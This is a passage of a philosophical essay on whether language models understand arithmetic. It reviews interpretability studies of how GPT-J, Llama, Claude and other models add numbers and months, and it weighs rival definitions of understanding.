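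Researchers disagree about whether a network's behaviour has a single correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, believe that it has one ideal explanation, which researchers can approach. They require an explanation to match what happens at every layer of the network, so two algorithms with the same outputs are still different explanations. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. They think researchers should judge a division by whether it helps them explain, predict and control the network, just as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without regarding one level as the real one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists "Interpretation vs. Truth" among the field's open problems.

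If Williams and colleagues are right, a network might have the organisation that understanding requires when divided one way and lack it when divided another. A defender of the condition could count only verdicts that hold on every acceptable division. That would leave some cases undecided, but it would probably still distinguish the table network from the trained one. The same few circles contribute to all of the trained network's answers, whether we describe it as a Clock, a Pizza or a set of approximate cosets.

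For the same reason, the condition shouldn't demand one particular algorithm. One person might work out 55 + 71 as 55 + 70 + 1, and another as 50 + 70 with 5 + 1 added on, and we wouldn't say that only one of them understood addition. Crediting Clocks and not Pizzas would be just as arbitrary. Even the template that McCracken and colleagues propose is too narrow for this purpose, because it excludes the rule network, and with it any person who adds normally and then subtracts 113. The condition should instead name something these methods share, such as using the same parts to answer many instances.

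Nor should it require one part to do the whole task. A single Pizza circle gives almost no information about some pairs, but the network as a whole gets them right. Queloz and Beckmann argue against assuming that understanding must sit in one mechanism. Their comparison of a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors, so that no juror ever grasps the entire case, also fits a Pizza network.

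More systems meet a looser condition, including the pocket calculator, which uses the same parts for many sums. Reusing parts distinguishes a general method from stored answers, but if understanding requires anything more, another condition will have to cover it.

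## Addition and understanding in large language models

Nobody can list every question a large language model might receive. The model is trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, not specifically to add, and its arithmetic shares weights with spelling, geography and everything else it learns. Researchers have nonetheless examined how several of these models add. Most of this work concerns GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the Llama 3 family, open models from 2021 to 2024, and some concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Far stronger models exist now, so these studies show what networks of this kind can learn, but not how the best current ones add.

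### Ten thousand sums

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on ordinary addition, using every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. That is 10,000 sums, fewer than the table modulo 113 contains. Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0% right (about 200 mistakes), GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, and all three struggled with larger numbers. By score alone, the small network ranks above all three, although it can only add modulo 113.

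Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J also places numbers on circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the period-10 circle, 14 shares its position with 24 and 94, so the position gives the last digit. The model also places numbers along a line in order of size. A circle and a line together make a *helix*, the shape of a spiral staircase. GPT-J receives each of these numbers as a single symbol rather than as separate digits, so it presumably learned the decimal periods from the way people use numbers in text.

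To test whether the model uses the helix, researchers ran it on sums with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal activity for that number. Inserting the real activity for the right number raised the right answer's score by up to 8.34. Inserting a point on the fitted helix, which takes only nine coordinates, raised it by up to 7.21. A fit of the same size that used powers of the number instead of waves raised it by at most 3.09.

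In GPT-J, attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carries the two helices to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock, after the method in the small network. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, and suppose that it uses the trigonometric identities. The Clock and the Pizza differ in this step, so the evidence does not establish that GPT-J uses the Clock.

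In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia and two sizes of Llama 3. They argue instead that these models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each push the model towards plausible answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to features such as whether the first number is even. The combined effect of these rules favours the correct answer, 158, though no single rule produces it.

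For each of the four basic operations, Nikankin and colleagues picked out the 200 most influential neurons in each of Llama 3's 16 later layers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of them to some simple rule. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. They conclude that the models neither memorise arithmetic nor have a robust algorithm for it.

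They also tested why the model fails. On problems it got wrong, the neurons together gave the right answer slightly less support, even though more rules applied on average than on problems it got right. In Pythia's training, the rules built up gradually from the earliest stage at which it could do arithmetic reasonably well, and the researchers found no earlier method that the rules had replaced. This differs from the small network, which switched late in training from memorisation to a general method.

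The two accounts partly overlap. A neuron that fires when the answer is even can be described either as following a heuristic or as reading the period-2 circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as waves and straight lines, and these fits preserved about 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave. Nikankin and colleagues, writing before that study about earlier evidence of such waves, regard them as only part of a wider mixture. They have a point, but a mixture of partial rules can still be an algorithm. Each circle in the small network also leaves several possible answers, and the sum over all the circles determines which one the network gives.

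The language models clearly lack the small network's reliability. This doesn't show that they have no general method, since a person who knows how to carry can still make mistakes when adding.

### One adder for months, weekdays and numbers

Language models also represent the months as points on a circle, in calendar order. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February, although the question is a modular addition that rotating the circle would solve more directly. The model uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

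The main evidence comes from copying activity between prompts. Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the model's activity that encodes the answer to "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, and the model then tended to answer "February". When they copied activity from a question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, perhaps because month questions never require a hundreds digit. It never answered with a month. When two month questions had the same answer but different ordinary sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, copying their activity produced different numbers.

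Much of the adding happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. When the researchers switched off all the other neurons in the layer, accuracy fell only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that work on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For a sum of 14, the period-5 circle can't distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19, but the period-20 circle can.

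The circle of months is a poor guide to how the model computes. The researchers found a circle where the model reads the word "August" and another for the answer in layers 22 to 25, but they could not find one in layer 18, where the model adds. Anyone who inferred the method from the circles alone would have described the wrong one. This supports the caution of Nanda and colleagues, who called the waves in their small network only suggestive until they had other evidence.

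Llama's adder has some of the breadth that the small network lacks, since one mechanism handles cycles of 7, 12 and 24 as well as sums with no cycle. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann cite it as a "truly general and reliable algorithm" that gives us a reason to trust the model on new cases. That seems too generous, because for steps of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answers 97% of questions about hours, 92% about weekdays and only 82% about months. Most errors occur when the answer passes the end of the cycle.

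The model also can't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24. It can work out which month comes six months after August, but it does badly on the same calculation in mathematical terms.

When the model gets a question about months wrong, it has often added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month. For such questions, including which month is twenty months after October, Feucht and colleagues copied the model's internal activity into an ordinary addition problem. In 63% of these tests, the model then gave the correct sum, which is 30 for the October question. The researchers did not analyse how the model converts sums into months, and they caution that other models may work differently.

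### Adding one way and explaining another

Unlike the small network, language models can explain arithmetic fluently, but the explanation may have little to do with how they calculate.

Queloz and Beckmann describe how researchers at Anthropic traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. One pathway uses stored associations to estimate that the sum is about 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum. Neither pathway could give the answer alone, but together they work whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. When someone asks Claude how it got 95, however, it describes the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens.

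The explanation is wrong about how Claude adds, but it is a good explanation of why 36 + 59 is 95. The abilities Hills lists concern the reasons for a fact, not the way someone arrived at it, so Claude could have several of them even though it computes sums by a different method. Queloz and Beckmann see this mismatch as an illustration of why a good explanation is weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person.

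*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model explained a concept correctly but failed to apply it. GPT-4o explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether "out" and "soft" rhyme, it correctly answered no.

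Mancoridis and colleagues call this illusion of understanding a "potemkin", after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A person who could explain the scheme and spot the error would probably not have written that line. Queloz and Beckmann object that there is something behind this façade, because the model really can state the rule and detect the mistake. But they concede that we can't tell from the model's answers whether it lacked a mechanism for producing rhymes or had one that something else overrode. Without evidence from inside the model, the safest description is that it can explain the rule but doesn't reliably follow it.

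### Misleading failures and misleading successes

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi journeys through Manhattan, written as lists of turns such as "N NW NE E". The model predicted each next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. Nearly all its turns were legal, but some of its routes implied impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that faced east. Its performance also dropped sharply when the researchers forced the taxi to turn away from its destination three-quarters of the time. They concluded that the model had come nowhere near learning the city's real streets.

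Beckmann, Queloz and André Freitas (2026) re-examined the model in *World Modelling in Transformers*. According to Queloz and Beckmann, they recovered a faithful map of Manhattan from its internal activity and traced the errors to a later step, in which the model marks where the taxi is on the map. This step works on journeys like those in training, but the mark is too faint on detours or on trips twice as long as any in training. Noise then builds up until the wrong intersection becomes active, and the model makes an illegal turn.

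A recovered map alone would be weak evidence, since a flexible enough translation can find almost any structure in a network's activity. The diagnosis is more convincing because it also explains which journeys go wrong. Two of its three authors have a philosophical stake in the result, so an independent check would help. Even if the diagnosis is right, the 2024 study showed an important limit in the model's abilities. A driver who has memorized a perfect map but loses track of where he is after a few detours still lacks some of the knowledge his passengers need him to have.

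Vafa and colleagues reported a different kind of gap in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer that predicted planetary orbits accurately but failed to apply Newtonian mechanics when adapted to new physics tasks. Kepler's laws predict orbits well without mentioning forces, so someone could know them and still be unable to work out a force. As with the taxi model, this failure doesn't prove that the network contains nothing Newtonian, but anyone who thinks it contains some Newtonian mechanics needs to find it.

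Queloz and Beckmann also describe models in which bad mechanisms override good ones. One model contains a circuit that detects whether an argument is valid from its form alone. The model is still less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions", because other mechanisms respond to the content and override the circuit. In another study, language models failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms had more influence on the output than reliable ones. When the researchers amplified the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%. This is much better evidence of a hidden ability than an excuse made after a failure, because the improvement came from strengthening mechanisms the models already had.

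A model's success can also be misleading. Researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and it did so reliably. But it relied on actors' names that happened to appear mostly in favourable or mostly in unfavourable reviews in its training data, and swapping one name for another often reversed its classification. Unlike the small network, which can be tested on every sum, a film review classifier can't be tested on every possible review, so good test results can't rule out such reversals.

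### Several mechanisms for one task

Queloz and Beckmann use the musical term *polyphony* for the way many mechanisms of uneven quality jointly produce a language model's answers. They distinguish two forms. In the first, several mechanisms must combine because none is enough alone, as when Claude adds 36 and 59. In the second, a model has several separate mechanisms, any of which could produce the answer alone.

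In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues (2026) report evidence of the second form. They searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could sustain its performance on a task with all the others blocked, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. Twenty searches produced multiple circuits with little overlap. If the model had only one circuit for the task, the searches should have kept finding it. Three connections seemed at first to form a common core, but whichever one they excluded, the search found another circuit without it.

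Searching for circuits by choosing which connections to keep is itself a kind of training, and it may assemble a working circuit that the intact model never uses as a unit. So the experiment shows that the model contains several sets of parts that could do the task, but not that several complete circuits are at work whenever the model performs it.

Some models do have working backups. In one task, GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence in which John and Mary visit a shop and John hands somebody a drink. The correct completion is "Mary", and certain attention heads copy the name from earlier in the sentence. If researchers suppress one of these heads, heads in later layers take over. Such backups make ablation a less reliable test of which parts a model uses. Removing the key frequencies from the small network ruined its answers, which was good evidence that it relied on them. But removing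 a part from a model with backups may change nothing, even if the intact model was using it.

Queloz and Beckmann warn against two mistakes about such models. The *localisation fallacy* is to infer that, because a sound circuit that performs a task in some cases is idle in others, nothing sound produces the answers in those other cases. The model may have a second sound circuit. The *heuristic exclusion fallacy* is to infer that, because an answer depends partly on a crude rule, it doesn't come from a sound procedure. The crude rule may be one part of such a procedure. For example, Claude's estimate of 92 is a crude guess, but together with the last digit it determines the sum.

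If the second inference is a fallacy, the title *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* overstates the finding. Finding heuristics in Llama 3 doesn't show whether they form a sound method when combined. That depends on how reliably they give the right answer together and whether they do so for reasons connected with addition.

Queloz and Beckmann build their definition of understanding around *sound circuitry*. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its internal states correspond, approximately and not by accident, to the parts of the subject that matter for the task, and that it uses this correspondence in a way that would reliably give right answers. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case if its output comes from sound circuitry that meets four conditions:

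1. The circuitry is present in the model.
2. The case activates it.
3. The model applies it to the case correctly.
4. It controls the output.

The circuitry may combine several mechanisms, and different cases may use different circuitry. Any claim that a model understands a subject must also specify a task and a range of cases. Within that range, a model's understanding can vary in *depth*, which depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is, and in *hold*, which depends on how reliably the circuitry controls the model's output.

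This definition handles a difficult stage in the small network's training well. After 9,000 passes, most of its general method was working, but remnants of memorisation still determined most of its answers to unseen sums, so by the fourth condition it did not yet understand what it was doing on those sums. Once trained, the network is completely reliable on its 12,769 cases, but its understanding is narrow because its circles work for only one modulus. Llama's adder is more general but less reliable. For example, when working out which month is twenty months after October, the model computes 30 and then names the wrong month.

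The definition relies heavily on the phrase "the parts of the subject that matter for the task". If we restrict the cases to reviews in which the actors' names do match the verdicts, the shortcut gives reliable answers. Queloz and Beckmann can still exclude it because an actor's name has nothing to do with whether a review is favourable, but that judgment comes from us and not from the model's circuitry. They also require an "independently warranted" interpretation of the model's internal states. They are right to require this, because researchers can easily read an algorithm into a network, but they don't explain in detail what would provide the warrant.

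### Whether we can do without the question

Some people see no need for such a definition. They include indifferentists, who care only about results, and what Queloz and Beckmann call "deflationists", who say we should describe language models in mathematical or statistical terms and never as understanding anything.

Queloz and Beckmann answer the deflationists with what they call the *reintroduction argument*. They use their example of the doctor with an unusual case. A mathematical description of the model doesn't help her decide whether to trust its diagnosis, because the same description applies to both a good diagnosis and a ludicrous one. If she says that both are pattern-matching but that some patterns reflect how the disease works, she then needs to know which kind of pattern the model used.

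A doctor might ask whether the model's answer would change if the causes of the disease changed, whether it would stay the same if irrelevant details of the case changed, or whether the model's claims about the disease fit together. Philosophers have proposed each of these as a mark of understanding. According to Queloz and Beckmann, the doctor has therefore reintroduced the concept of understanding without using the word.

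The argument shows that the doctor needs to distinguish good mechanisms from bad ones, but it is less clear that this distinction amounts to understanding. An engineer choosing between two thermometers also wants to know which one responds to temperature and which is stuck at a value that happens to be right today. She can ask what would happen if the room got warmer without wondering whether either thermometer understands heat. Queloz and Beckmann might reply that a diagnosis calls for finer distinctions than a thermometer does. A deflationist could accept all their distinctions and still reserve the word "understanding" for something more, such as conscious grasp.

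The evidence about addition counts more strongly against a cruder form of deflationism, which Beckmann and Queloz also describe. On this view, a language model only tracks which words tend to follow which, and is in effect a more flexible version of Block's machine. The model does learn to predict the next word, but that leaves open how it makes the prediction. A record of which words follow "six months after August" would not contain a number that researchers could move into a different sum to make the model answer 14. Someone who accepts this can still call the mechanism statistical, but not superficial in the sense the crude view requires.

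The indifferentists also have a better case than the doctor's predicament suggests. Regulators approve some drugs based on trials even though nobody knows how the drugs work. A trial measures how patients do on average, and a large random sample of diagnoses could measure how often a model is right. Queloz and Beckmann would answer that the doctor can't judge this patient's case from an average. That is fair, but doctors often prescribe drugs despite the same uncertainty.

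Looking inside the model probably can't give her what she wants yet, either. In Queloz and Beckmann's best example, Claude 3.5 Haiku received a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and had to name one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. Researchers found internal features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt never mentioned the condition. When they suppressed these features, the model asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits a rival diagnosis. This is good evidence that the model used pre-eclampsia to arrive at visual disturbances. The researchers also traced how it answered a few similar prompts, but in a case about chest pain they couldn't tell whether it was weighing two diagnoses against each other. Queloz and Beckmann accept that the pre-eclampsia result supports trust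 only for that type of diagnosis in that type of case.

The problem is worse for the strongest current models, which are too complex for anyone to reverse-engineer in full. Queloz and Beckmann argue that larger models may be more likely to find general methods, for example because simple solutions take up a larger share of the possible weight settings. They acknowledge that a model better equipped to find such methods may not have found them, or may not use them. Often nobody can examine the circuitry, so they suggest testing behaviour instead, by checking whether a model's answers stay the same when we reword a question and change when we alter something relevant.

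In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2026) warn against judging language models by what would be true of a person. One form of this bias is to take a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability, when something else caused the failure. For instance, a model that has to answer at once can do only a limited amount of computation, and it may succeed if it can write out intermediate steps. Another form is to dismiss a method as not really competent because people don't use it. On this view, Claude's method of addition can't be dismissed just because schools don't teach it.

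The second warning resembles Block's point about Martians, and it seems right. The first needs more care, because almost any failure could have a cause other than a missing ability. Someone who excuses a model's mistakes should be able to say what would reveal the ability, as the researchers did when they restored the bracket-matching answers by amplifying mechanisms the models already had. Excusing Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes in adding months meets the same standard, because researchers could recover the right sum from many of its wrong answers. Nobody has yet reported a comparable test for GPT-4o's rhyme of "out" with "soft" in a poem.
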